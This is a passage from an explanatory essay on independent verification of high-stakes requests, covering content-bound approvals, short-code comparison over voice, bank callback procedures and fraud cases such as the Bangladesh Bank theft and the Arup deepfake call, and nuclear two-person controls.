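Syed and colleagues propose a stricter version for cryptocurrency exchanges. The customer confirms the recipient, amount, currency and network to a service separate from the exchange's withdrawal system. That service signs a record of the instruction that expires and can be used only once. The withdrawal system builds the transaction, but it can't create or change the customer's instruction. Before anyone signs the transaction, independent software decodes it and compares it with the record. The payment stops if any detail differs or if the software can't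 work out what part of the transaction does. Routine approvals can't change the wallet's own code, a rule that would have blocked the transaction the Bybit hackers used.

Syed and colleagues tested a simplified version of this on artificial records. It rejected all 1,200 bad requests and accepted all 3,000 good ones. When they compromised the service that records customers' instructions, malicious requests got through, although a separate spending limit capped the loss. The test did not include real transactions or customers, so it shows that the rules are consistent but not that an exchange could run them safely. It also shows that content binding only moves the trust to whatever records the original instruction, so a separate limit is useful.

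The request to copy model weights had neither link. Binding the approval to the copy would require the approval to name the exact model file, the destination and an expiry time, and the copying software to refuse anything else.

### Comparing a short code by voice

Content binding is harder when people are using different computers and don't trust the network between them. Suppose Alice, the head of infrastructure, sends a copy request to Bob, the head of security. Bob wants to know whether the request on his screen is the one Alice sent. He could phone her and read the whole request aloud, but this is impractical if it includes a long configuration file.

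Each of their computers could instead calculate a fingerprint of the request, a number that changes if any part of the request changes. A full fingerprint is safe to compare but tedious to read aloud. Vaudenay (2005), in *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels Based on Short Authenticated Strings*, notes that a 160-bit fingerprint takes 16 short English words.

Reading only the first six digits of the fingerprint is quicker but unsafe. An attacker can make small changes to a forged request, such as adding spaces, until its fingerprint begins with the same six digits. That takes about a million tries, which a computer can finish in seconds.

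Cryptographers solve this by having both computers contribute random numbers that the attacker can't predict. *Secure Key Establishment for Device-to-Device Communications* (2014) describes a typical procedure for two phones that want to agree on a secret key. Adapted to Alice's request, and using decimal digits for simplicity, it works like this:

1. Alice's computer picks a random six-digit number, say 482,913. It sends Bob's computer the request and a commitment, a value calculated from the request and the number. The commitment works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the number from it, and Alice's computer can't change the number later.
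2. Bob's computer picks its own random number, say 730,254, and sends it to Alice's computer.
3. Alice's computer reveals its number. Bob's computer checks that the number and the request fit the commitment.
4. Both computers add the two numbers and keep the last six digits, which gives 213,167. Alice reads this code to Bob over the phone, and he compares it with the code on his screen.

Without the commitment, an attacker between the two computers could make the codes match on a forged request. Suppose Alice's computer sent 482,913 openly. The attacker could intercept the message and send Bob a forged request with a number of the attacker's choice, such as 100,000. Bob's computer would reply with 730,254 and display the sum, 830,254. The attacker would then subtract 482,913 from 830,254 and send Alice's computer the result, 347,341, as if it came from Bob. Both screens would show 830,254,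 and Bob would approve the forgery.

The commitment forces the attacker to send Alice's computer a number before her computer reveals its own. The attacker therefore can't use subtraction to find the number that would make the codes match, and has to guess. Finishing the exchange with Alice first doesn't help, because the attacker would know her number but would have to commit to a number for Bob before seeing his. In either order, a six-digit code leaves the attacker one chance in a million per attempt.

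A participant in the mailing-list discussion *Short Auth Strings* (2014) points out that a faster computer doesn't improve the attacker's odds, because the attacker can't test guesses in private. Each wrong guess gives Alice and Bob different codes, which they will notice. An attacker who could try 10,000 times would have about a 1% chance of success, so staff should treat a mismatch as a possible attack and not simply try again.

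*ZRTP* (Zimmermann, 2011) uses the same idea to protect encrypted phone calls. The two phones calculate a short code from the encryption keys they agree on, and the callers read it to each other. If an eavesdropper sits between them with a separate key for each caller, the codes will differ. Zimmermann calculates that a 16-bit code gives the eavesdropper one chance in 65,536 of escaping detection. Without the commitment, the eavesdropper could try many keys for each side until two produced the same code. For a six-digit code, a thousand keys on each side would make a million pairs and give about a 63% chance of a match.

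Many people have unknowingly used a version of this when pairing Bluetooth devices. Bluetooth SIG's *Bluetooth Pairing Part 4* describes a method in which two devices each display a six-digit number and the user confirms that the numbers match. One person can see both screens, so nobody has to recognize a voice.

### Where does code comparison fail?

The procedure protects against an attacker on the network, but it assumes that Alice's and Bob's computers haven't been compromised. If malware controls Bob's computer, it can display any code and any request. It could even run the procedure correctly and show the right code beside a different request, as happened at Bybit. Zimmermann makes the same point about calls, where a matching code doesn't mean that your partner's phone is free of spyware. An organization can reduce this risk by using a simple, separate device to calculate the code and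 display it with the request.

The other assumption is that Alice and Bob can recognize each other's voices. *Exchanging Keys with Authentication and Identity Protection for Secure Voice Communication* (2022) reports a computer-checked analysis of a protocol for encrypted calls. Comparing the code by voice protected the call as well as digital signatures did, but the analysis assumed that callers can identify each other by voice. AI voice cloning now makes this doubtful. An attacker who controls the call could use a clone of Alice's voice to read Bob the code shown on his screen.

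Zimmermann's 2011 specification, quoted in *Short Auth Strings*, argued that an attacker would find it hard to break into a live conversation and insert a false code at exactly the right moment. That was a reasonable argument when altering a voice took specialist signal processing, but it is much weaker against software that can speak in someone's voice for a whole conversation. *PakeMail* (2021) reported that some researchers already considered voice comparison obsolete. It cites an experiment in which listeners could not tell a fake voice reading such codes from the real one in about half of cases.

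One response is to have the phones verify the caller. In *CallShield* (2026), the receiver's phone sends a random challenge as sound within the call, and the caller's phone replies with a value calculated from the challenge and a secret key that both phones hold. An attacker who has only a cloned voice fails because they lack the key. But an attacker who takes over the phone also gets the key, so this defends against a different attack than recognizing the voice by ear does. Meeting in person avoids the problems of cloned voices and compromised phones, if Alice and Bob already know each other and can read the request from something other than a compromised computer.

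A matching code also can't show whether the request is wise, or whether someone has threatened or misled Alice.

### A test for independence

Whether two checks are independent depends on the attacker. A code sent to a phone is independent of someone who has stolen only a password, but not of someone who controls the phone. Four questions can help to show whether a second check adds real protection:

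1. If an attacker controlled any one device, account, tool or person behind the first check, would the second check still catch a bad request?
2. Did the second checker get the facts, and the requester's contact details, from a source that the first channel could not alter?
3. Can the second checker see the exact action in a form that a person can understand, and will the system refuse to do anything else?
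4. Can the second checker refuse without depending on someone who wants the answer to be yes?

A "no" to any of them means that the second check adds less than it seems to. Bybit's signers fail on the first three.

Suppose the head of security phones the head of infrastructure before approving the weight copy. If the number comes from an online directory that uses the same identity provider as the ticket system, one intruder might control both, so a printed list is safer. As with the supplier's invoice, the head of security has to read the destination address aloud instead of asking only whether the request is genuine. Even then, the head of infrastructure may check the address against the email in which the AI assistant filled it in. The call is an independent check of the destination only if one of them gets the address directly from the company that runs the new data center.

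## How do banks confirm payment instructions?

Banks and their business customers usually combine several checks for a large payment, so a thief who defeats one still has to get past the others. Most of the steps are common, though the details vary between companies.

### A $4 million payment

Suppose a manufacturer owes a supplier $4 million, and the supplier emails to say it has changed banks. One employee enters the payment in the bank's online system, and a second has to approve it. Banks call this form of dual control maker-checker. According to Citi's *Deepfake Fraud Defense Framework* (2026), companies that use the bank's payment system can require up to nine levels of approval and cap the amount each level can release. They can also restrict staff to pre-approved payment templates, so nobody can type in a new account number.

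The new account number needs a check of its own. Taft's *AI-Powered Fraud*, a law firm's advice to companies, sets out a strict callback procedure for any change to a supplier's bank details:

1. The supplier requests the change in writing on its letterhead.
2. The company phones two named representatives of the supplier separately, on numbers that both companies agreed in advance.
3. A manager reviews and approves the change.
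4. The company waits at least 48 hours before using the new account.

Two separate calls protect against a single hijacked phone or dishonest person at the supplier. It also helps if the representatives read the account number aloud from their own records, because a busy person may confirm digits read to them without checking.

The bank may also phone the manufacturer before it releases an unusual payment, to check that the manufacturer really sent the order. The manufacturer calls the supplier to check that the account really belongs to the supplier, so neither call can replace the other.

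Next, the bank can compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account. Citi offers a service that warns the customer if they don't match, though not in every market. Finally, the company or its bank can hold the first payment to a new account for a day or two. Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* that delay is one of the most useful defenses against fraud that uses AI. They write that traditional wire fraud took two or three days of emails, but criminals who use cloned voices and faces often finish in under 90 minutes.

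| Step | Attack it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Two employees enter and approve | One dishonest employee or one stolen login | A forged email that both employees believe |
| Company calls the supplier | A forged or altered email with new bank details | An attacker who controls the supplier's phone line or has changed the number on file |
| Bank calls the company | A thief who is using the company's login | A deceived employee, who will sincerely confirm the order |
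| Bank matches name and account | An account in an unrelated name | An account that a thief opened in a name close to the supplier's |
| First payment waits | A fraud that depends on speed | A fraud that nobody questions before the wait ends |

Approval levels, limits and templates may all be settings in one online system. Anyone who takes over an administrator's account could then remove several protections at once, so changing the settings should also require two people. Calling the supplier helps partly because the call takes place outside that system.

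### Who bears the loss?

In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted, decides who pays when a thief sends a wire transfer order in a company's name. The bank normally bears the loss if the customer didn't authorize the order. Iowa Legislature's *Authorized and verified payment orders*, the state's version of the key section, shifts the loss to the customer if three conditions hold:

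- The bank and the customer agreed on a security procedure for verifying orders.
- The procedure was a "commercially reasonable" way to protect against unauthorized orders.
- The bank proves that it accepted the order in good faith and followed both the procedure and any written instructions from the customer that restricted payments.

A judge decides whether the procedure was commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, the usual size, type and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. A procedure may therefore be adequate for a shop with small weekly payments but not for a manufacturer that sends millions.

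A customer who turns down a good procedure may have to bear the loss from a fraudulent payment. If the bank offered a reasonable procedure and the customer chose a weaker one, the law treats the weaker one as reasonable too, provided the customer agreed in writing to be bound by it. Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, had declined dual control when thieves used its login to wire $440,000 abroad. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the company, not its bank, had to bear the loss.

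Under the next section of Article 4A, the customer can also avoid the loss by proving that the thief was not someone it had entrusted with payments and did not get access or information from a source the customer controlled. That is difficult to prove when the thief got in through the customer's own computers.

These rules encourage banks to offer strong procedures and customers to accept them, but they do much less about deception. If the manufacturer's own staff send $4 million to a criminal because they believed a forged email, the company authorized the order, so the quality of the bank's procedure usually doesn't matter. The company may also have to pay twice. Taft notes that some courts have held that a company still owed its supplier when the supplier didn't know about the fraud and the company was in the best position to prevent it.

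### The Bangladesh Bank theft

Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, keeps dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In 2016 it ordered payments from this account over SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international transfers. A printer in Dhaka automatically printed SWIFT's acknowledgments, which gave staff a paper record to check.

The U.S. Department of Justice attributes the attack to a North Korean government team and says the hackers first broke into the bank's network with phishing emails (*North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, 2018). In a 2016 Reuters investigation, Das and Spicer report that the hackers obtained a SWIFT operator's credentials, installed six types of malware and made several short test runs. The bank had no firewall and had linked its SWIFT computers with second-hand $10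 switches.

The first fraudulent order arrived at about 9:55 a.m. in New York on Thursday, February 4. It was late evening in Dhaka, most staff had gone home, and the weekend began the next day. Another 34 followed over the next four hours, bringing the total to nearly $1 billion.

The New York Fed rejected all 35 orders because they lacked the names of the intermediary banks that would pass the money on. The hackers added the missing details and sent the orders again. This time five went through automatically, totaling $101 million. Reuters (2016) reported that the Fed had blocked four of them hours earlier.

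The orders passed because they now had the right format and valid SWIFT authentication, but they were otherwise very strange. Most were payments to individuals, whereas Bangladesh Bank had made no payments to individuals in the previous eight months and had averaged fewer than two orders per working day. The Fed usually looked for unusual patterns only on the day after a payment.

The Fed's staff became suspicious and sent Bangladesh Bank a query about 12 of the orders at the end of Thursday. They sent two more on Friday, one of them about four payments that the Fed had already made. All three queries went over SWIFT to computers that the hackers controlled. According to an analysis by the security firm BAE Systems, reported by Fortune (2016), the hackers' malware could delete records of outgoing transfers, intercept incoming confirmations, alter the balances in the logs, and tamper with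 the printouts. BAE Systems' *Two bytes to $951m* (2016) concludes that this tampering would have slowed the response and given the thieves more time to launder the money.

On Friday morning a Bangladesh Bank official went to collect the printouts and found none. The printer had failed before, so the official assumed it had broken again, asked colleagues to fix it, and left. Bloomberg's *Empty Printer Tray Among Missed Cues Cited in Bangladesh Hack* reports that a government inquiry later listed several such lapses. A contract worker had disabled the antivirus software, and staff had kept a file of user names and passwords on a server.

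Staff managed to print the messages at about 12:30 p.m. on Saturday, and saw the fraudulent orders and the Fed's queries for the first time. They had no good way to reach New York. They sent three emails to an address on the Fed's website, phoned several times and sent a fax, but the Fed monitored those contacts only on weekdays. On Monday they got SWIFT working again and sent an urgent message. That evening, New York time, the Fed told them that it had alerted the other banks. By then $81 million had disappeared into casinos in the Philippines. A bank had already reversed the remaining $20 million because of a spelling mistake in one order.

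The Fed avoided paying the other 30 orders largely by luck. The address of a Philippine bank branch in the orders included the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. The match prompted staff to look more closely.

The printer relied on the same computers that the hackers had compromised, so its paper records weren't an independent check. The missing pages were still a useful warning, and a stricter rule would have treated an empty tray as a possible attack until someone had proved otherwise. The Fed's queries had the same flaw, because they relied on the same channel as the payment instructions they were questioning. A phone call to a duty officer would have avoided this, although perhaps nobody would have answered at 4 a.m. in Dhaka. Banks therefore also need to hold payments until their queries are answered, whereas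 the Fed had already made five payments before it asked about any of them.

Das and Spicer report that the New York Fed later set up a 24-hour emergency hotline for its roughly 250 account holders, most of them central banks. The U.S. Department of Justice later alleged that North Korean hackers had tried to steal more than $1.2 billion from banks in several countries between 2015 and 2019 by sending fraudulent SWIFT messages. Swift warned customers about malware that targeted the PDF reader some banks used to check their confirmations, so someone who checked every confirmation on an infected computer could still have been misled.

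It is still unclear whether anyone inside Bangladesh Bank helped with the 2016 theft. A government panel suspected that year that someone had, but gave no details. In June 2026 Naya Diganta's *আতিউরসহ অভিযুক্ত ৬৪ জন* reported that a draft police charge sheet accused 64 parties, including the bank's former governor. These are allegations, and in November 2026 the deadline for the investigators' report slipped for the hundredth time, according to the news site bdnews24.com.

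### The Arup video call

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. According to Hong Kong police, the employee suspected phishing at first, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

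The participants were all fake, and Taft puts their number at five. The employee made 15 transfers worth about $25 million and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

The criminals had arranged both the message and the call, so the call only looked like a second channel. They also controlled every face and voice on it, so the apparent confirmation from several people came from a single group, and the five participants had a β of 1 in the beta factor model.

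A callback would probably have exposed the fraud. If the employee had left the meeting and phoned the chief financial officer on a number in the company's records, they would have reached the real one. The check with head office that finally revealed the fraud was a callback, but it came too late. Citi now advises companies not to rely on seeing or hearing an executive. It recommends an independent review of each payment in a batch, which in a case like Arup's would give a second person 15 chances to ask what the money was for. That person would need to know more than the employee did, or they might just repeat the story about a secret transaction.

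### Two frauds that failed

In July 2024 an executive at the carmaker Ferrari received messages and then a phone call from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. According to press reports, the caller imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent and wanted help with a confidential deal. The executive asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

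A personal question works when the answer isn't in anything the attacker can read. If Vigna had recommended the book in an email, a criminal with access to his mailbox might have known the title. Questions about in-person conversations are therefore safest. Personal questions work less well than callbacks as a routine procedure, because a clerk may share no such memories with a supplier or a distant executive.

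In the other case, described in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), criminals tricked a city government office in Oregon into wiring more than $6 million in April 2025. A month earlier, a home buyer in Missouri had reported sending over $1.3 million to the same account, and the FBI's fraud team had asked the receiving bank to freeze it. So when the city's money arrived, the receiving bank contacted the city's bank to confirm the instructions. They were fraudulent, and the city's bank recalled the wire.

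No one in the city's payment process caught the fraud. The receiving bank caught it because, luckily for the city, another victim had already reported the account. The criminals could not have altered that information by deceiving the city's staff.

### How much do criminals steal, and how much do callbacks prevent?

The FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025. Reported losses averaged about $123,000 per complaint and totaled $3.05 billion, up 10% from $2.77 billion in 2024. Only investment fraud cost victims more. Across all types of crime, 22,364 complaints involved AI, and their losses of $893 million were still a small part of the total of nearly $21 billion. The AI figures probably miss cases in which victims never learned that the criminals had used AI.

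Reporting payment fraud quickly can save much of the money. In 2025 the FBI's team for freezing stolen funds acted on 3,900 incidents in which criminals had tried to steal $1.16 billion. It helped freeze $679 million, or 58%, though this rate covers only the cases the team took up. Jagtiani and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 22% of organizations recovered at least three quarters of the money they lost to payment fraud in 2024, down from 41% in 2023.

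In the United Kingdom, criminals stole just over £450 million in 2024 by persuading people to send payments themselves. This was 2% less than the year before, and the number of cases fell by 20%. Jagtiani and colleagues link the decline to investment in systems that detect and interrupt suspicious payments, but the figures don't separate the effect of these systems from other causes.

None of these statistics measures how often callbacks stop fraud. The FBI counts complaints, and a clerk who phones a supplier, learns that the new account is false and cancels the payment may never file one, because nothing was lost. The statistics also don't separate out companies that made a callback and still lost money. U.S. Bank's *AI Fraud* and Taft both recommend callbacks without giving a success rate. The case for callbacks rests on incidents like Arup's and on the general reasoning for using a second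 channel.

Companies could collect better evidence themselves. Taft suggests simulated attacks on the employees who can change supplier details, and U.S. Bank suggests test phone calls. If a company sent its own staff 50 realistic requests to change a bank account, it could count how many they verified by phone and how many they processed without checking. This would show how reliably staff follow the procedure, but not how well the procedure works against a criminal who has prepared for it.

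### How callbacks fail

The phone number on file for a supplier may belong to an attacker, who can write to the company as the supplier, announce a new number, and wait a few weeks before asking for a change of bank account. A clerk who follows the procedure will then phone the attacker. A change of phone number therefore deserves the same scrutiny as a change of bank account, including a call to the old number. Taft recommends that companies name the supplier's authorized representatives in the contract and confirm their numbers regularly, such as once a year.

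Criminals can also take over a genuine number. In a SIM swap, they persuade or bribe a phone company to move the victim's number to a SIM card they hold, so calls to the victim reach them. The FBI received 971 complaints of SIM swapping in 2025, with losses of $17 million. That is small next to the losses from business email compromise, but an attacker who wants $4 million may think the extra work is worthwhile. Calling two people on separate lines makes the fraud harder, especially if the bank can reach one of them through the company's main switchboard.

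AI voice cloning makes a hijacked phone line more dangerous. In a callback, the clerk normally relies on the number, not the voice, to reach the right person, which is an advantage now that people so often fail to notice clones. But if an attacker has taken over the supplier's line and can also imitate the supplier's voice, the clerk has no obvious reason for doubt. U.S. Bank warns that criminals can make a convincing voice from as little as three to ten seconds of good audio. Jagtiani and colleagues describe a bank manager who approved a $35 million transfer after an incoming call that used a synthetic version of an executive's voice, although the manager had spoken to the real executive before.

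The simplest way to defeat a callback is to persuade someone not to make it. Criminals say that a deal will collapse within the hour, that the matter is secret, or that the chief executive is about to board a plane. According to Citi, they often move the conversation to unofficial channels early in the fraud, which may also break record-keeping rules at a regulated firm. Staff who have never refused a senior executive may find it hard to do so when millions of dollars seem to be at stake.

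A company can reduce the pressure to skip a callback by allowing no exceptions. If the chief financial officer can waive the call, so can anyone who successfully impersonates them. A strict rule also protects the clerk, who can say that the system won't release the money until the call is complete. The rule will sometimes lead to a late fee or annoy a supplier. The company can limit these problems by agreeing in advance on a backup contact who answers at night and on weekends, which neither Bangladesh Bank nor the New York Fed had in 2016.

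## How do nuclear forces authenticate an order and prevent one person from acting alone?

Nuclear forces check orders more strictly than banks do, because nobody can recall a missile, while a bank can sometimes recall a fraudulent wire. Rejecting a genuine order is also more dangerous for nuclear forces, because an enemy who expected the weapons not to fire might be more willing to attack. Public sources describe the US system in the most detail, although some of them are decades old and much of the system is secret.

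### From the president to the launch crew

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, reconstructs the process from documents and interviews with former officials. A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase known as the football, which holds communications equipment and a list of prepared strike options. The president also has a plastic card, known as the biscuit, with a code from the National Security Agency. The code only shows that the caller is the president and doesn't launch any weapons.

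An order would go through roughly these steps:

1. The president contacts a command center, probably the one at the Pentagon. According to Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020), in *Right of Launch*, the duty officer reads out a sequence of letters and the president gives the matching response from the card.
2. The command center turns the chosen option into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. The message contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes, and codes that unlock the missiles. Sending it takes about a minute.
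3. In an underground launch center, two officers copy the message onto a template and check that it is complete and in the right format. If part of it is garbled, they ask for a repeat, and another launch center can supply it.
4. The officers open a locked box, take out a sealed authenticator, and compare its codes with those in the message. Nobody is supposed to have seen these codes before.
5. If the codes match, the officers enter the strike plan and the unlock codes. At the launch time, they turn their keys together.

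Land-based missiles could leave about two minutes after the crew receives the order, and submarine missiles after about 15.

The box also holds the launch keys. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training*, based mainly on the recollections of retired airman Mitch Cannon, describes it as a small red box with two combination locks, so neither officer can open it alone. The arriving crew checks the contents and secures the box with its own locks. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) allowed one officer to sleep on duty, but both had to be awake whenever the authenticator container was unlocked. Both also had to authenticate an order before acting on it.

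The launch keys also require two people. The switches for the Titan II, an older missile, were too far apart for one person to operate both at once (Wellerstein 2018, *Two-man rule*).

Two officers could still conspire, so launching the land-based missiles requires a second crew. Five crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and a launch takes "votes" from two of them. Under the 1996 rules, a single vote started a timer of at least 30 minutes, or six hours on one type of system, during which another crew could cancel the launch. The voting also protects against crews that refuse a genuine order, since two crews can launch the missiles even if the other three do nothing.

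Cannon recalls an old saying among missile crews: if the cook brings a launch message with your lunch and it authenticates, you act on it. The crew checks the message against a card in the box, so it doesn't matter how the message arrived, whereas a callback relies on the phone number. A cloned voice wouldn't help an impostor much, because the duty officer relies on the president's card.

But people can lose their cards. Knight-Boyle cites reports that Bill Clinton mislaid his for months. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in a pocket, and the FBI later recovered it from the trash.

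### How a code can protect a message

An enemy who controlled the radio link could try to send a false order or alter a real one. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, shows the difference between these attacks with a simplified example. A commander orders "attack Russia" or "attack China" by sending a number from 000 to 999. The commander and the crew have secretly agreed that even numbers mean Russia, odd numbers mean China, and a genuine number leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. "Attack Russia" is therefore 012 or 686, and "attack China" is 349.

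An enemy who knows the scheme but not the secret has one chance in 337 of inventing a number that the crew will accept. Altering a genuine order is much easier. An enemy who intercepts 012 and knows that it means Russia can add 337 to get 349. The remainder is still 12, but the number is now odd, so the crew will attack China.

The scheme fails because both orders use the same remainder. If each order had its own secret remainder, an enemy who had seen the code for one would have to guess the other from 336 possibilities. This is a kind of content binding, because each code authenticates only one order. The secret also has to change after every use, since a genuine message reveals part of it. A well-designed one-time code is secure however fast the enemy's computer is, because the intercepted message does not help narrow down the guess.

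### The two-person concept

The same principle applies to maintenance, transport and storage, where a technician alone with a warhead could do great harm without any launch order. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires each unit to mark out no-lone zones, where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. It calls this the two-person concept. Two people count as a team only if each of them:

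- holds certification under the Personnel Reliability Program, which vets people who work with nuclear weapons
- knows the safety requirements of the task
- can promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure
- has completed nuclear safety training
- has been assigned to the task

The third condition, which NIST's definition also includes, matters most. The rules also require team members to stop a wrong act immediately. A guard who controls entry to a zone can't serve as the second person for someone inside it, and an unqualified visitor needs two escorts. A violation occurs whenever a lone person has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they don't touch it. Someone may briefly go out of sight, for example to use a lavatory, if they can't reach anything important from there.

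Seals show whether anyone has opened a component while it was unattended. Two people must install each seal, and the staff who store the seals can't install them. If a seal is broken, the unit must keep control of the system until it has investigated.

Vetting covers personal pressures as well as disloyalty. Missile officers need a Top Secret clearance, and according to *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training*, debts, trouble at home, a death in the family or a medicine that causes drowsiness can lead to suspension of an officer's certification. A temporary suspension doesn't count against the officer, which makes people more willing to report problems. The amnesty Segal proposed after the Binance theft follows the same reasoning.

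Launch crews also have a safeguard against coercion. Before they unlock the elevator for a visitor, the guard above ground has to give a code that confirms the guard's identity and that nobody is forcing the request. Such a code could have helped the two Northern Bank officials, although they might not have dared to use a warning signal while their families were held hostage.

### Six missiles from Minot

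In 2007 a US bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. The crew thought the warheads were dummies. Anderson lists five checks that should have caught the mistake:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Handlers compare the missiles in storage with a schedule | The schedule was out of date |
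| The ground crew waits for that inspection before moving anything | It didn't wait |
| The ground crew looks through a small window in each missile to see whether the warhead is real | Nobody looked |
| The driver calls in the identification numbers to a control center | Nobody there checked them |
| The navigator inspects the missiles before takeoff | The navigator didn't look at the wing with the live ones |

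After landing, the plane stood unguarded for nine hours before another ground crew discovered the warheads. They had been missing for 36 hours in all.

The airmen had replaced the official procedures with their own informal checklist, so the failures had a common cause. If each check had one chance in ten of failing and the checks were independent, all five would fail together once in 100,000 times. In the beta factor model, if a fifth of each check's failures came from a shared cause, all five would fail together about once in 50 times. People also tend to relax when they assume someone else has looked.

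The two-person concept doesn't solve this problem, because two people can both mistakenly believe that a warhead is a dummy. At Minot, the most direct check was to look through the window, which didn't depend on any schedule or database.

### The Hawaii missile alert

On January 13, 2018, phones, televisions and radios in Hawaii carried a warning that a ballistic missile was coming and that this was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency agency had sent it by mistake. Knight-Boyle, citing press reports from that day, attributes it to someone pressing the wrong button. The Federal Communications Commission later reported that the employee had mistaken an exercise message for a real warning. That mistake is harder to prevent, because a person who believes a missile is coming will click through any confirmation prompt.

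The military had detected no launch. The agency took 18 minutes to correct the alert by email and 38 minutes to text a correction to the phones that had received it. One person had been able to send the alert, but the agency wasn't ready to withdraw it. It later required two people for every alert and test.

The alert was a civil defense warning and was not part of the launch system. Knight-Boyle worries about what might have happened if it had come during a crisis with a nuclear-armed country, when officials might have wondered whether the missile was real or an enemy had hacked the warning system.

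### Permissive action links

In the early 1960s, the United States kept hundreds of nuclear weapons in allied countries under light guard. Anderson quotes a report by Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, about an aircraft ready on a runway with armed nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the sentry was asked what he would do if the pilot took off without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew, a member of the visiting party, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

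Kennedy ordered technical controls on the roughly 7,000 US weapons assigned to NATO commands. This led to the permissive action link, a coded lock inside the weapon that prevents it from arming until someone enters the right code. Early codes had four digits, and later ones had as many as 12. Modern weapons also have other mechanisms that make them useless if a thief tampers with them.

The code is only one of three conditions for a detonation. The president must have authorized it, the weapon must sense the right surroundings, such as the weightlessness of a missile in flight, and the officer in charge must give an unmistakable command. Someone who steals a bomb might get around one condition but is unlikely to satisfy all three.

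Blair and colleagues explain that missile warheads work differently, because crews unlock the permissive action links before fitting the warheads to the missile. A missile crew cannot launch without a separate unlock code, which arrives only with the president's order. The code is a better safeguard than the two keys alone, because two officers who spend long shifts together underground could agree to turn their keys without an order.

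Launch codes prevent unauthorized use only if they are secret. Anderson cites a claim by Blair that the Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 and misled several presidents about it. Others say the zeros applied to only one of the codes.

### If the president can't be reached

Under strict central control, an enemy might prevent a response by killing the president or cutting communications. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower therefore gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they couldn't reach him. Standing orders from 1957 to 1968 also called for an automatic full attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. President Johnson changed these orders on his advisers' recommendation, and later presidents gradually withdrew the remaining advance permissions.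 Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the risks outweighed the benefits.

Blair and colleagues argue that a similar danger returns after a first limited strike. A president about to board a helicopter might fear losing contact and release extra codes so that commanders could respond later. The most general of these would unlock every missile. Canceling it would require physically delivering new codes to each base and submarine, which takes about a day for land-based missiles and possibly weeks for submarines at sea.

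Britain accepts more of this risk. Safes on board its submarines hold everything the officers need to arm their missiles, along with a letter from the prime minister about when to use them.

Secret sharing, which Blakley and Shamir independently invented in 1979, lets a group replace an absent leader without trusting any one member. Suppose the unlock code is 7. The designer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. One officer receives the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and a third (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read the code, 7, where it crosses the vertical axis. An officer with only one point learns nothing useful, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere.

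The same geometry can enforce more complicated rules. In Anderson's example, two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals could recover the code. One practical problem is that a deputy who inherits a dead commander's share may end up with two shares.

### What does the system not check?

These procedures let the crew answer three of the four questions about a request unusually well: whether the order came from the president, whether the president is entitled to give it, and whether anybody has altered it. Air Force doctrine, as excerpted in The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations*, requires procedures to ensure that an order is "valid and authentic", but such an order can still be illegal or disastrous.

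The two-person rule applies to everyone below the president, whose power to decide alone is known as sole authority. The National Security Council put this authority in writing in 1948, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024. The president doesn't have to consult anyone, and an order is valid even if every adviser objects.

How much others could question an order depends on who starts the conversation. If satellites detect incoming missiles, the military contacts the president, who probably has less than ten minutes to decide. Ground radars provide a good independent check on the warning because they track missiles by a different physical principle from the infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a launch. But the radars may need about ten minutes to pick up a missile, so a president could act before they confirm the warning.

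If the president calls the military without warning, there is more time. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that in his old job he would first have asked his own operations center what was happening, then asked the president why they were discussing nuclear weapons. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but only the senior officers at the command center and Strategic Command would know enough to judge whether an order was legal. An underground launch crew sees only the coded message and presumes that orders received through the chain of command are lawful.

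Senior officials have sometimes improvised their own checks. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behavior, told military officials to come to him or to Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers to call him about any nuclear order from President Trump. Officers had no legal duty to follow either instruction, and a call might not have stopped a launch.

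### Should a second person have to agree?

An incident on a Soviet submarine shows the value of requiring more than one person's consent. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US ships dropped practice depth charges near the submarine B-59 to force it to surface. According to Anderson, its captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Three senior officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Arkhipov could not have known much more than the captain about what was happening outside, but the rule allowed him to block the launch.

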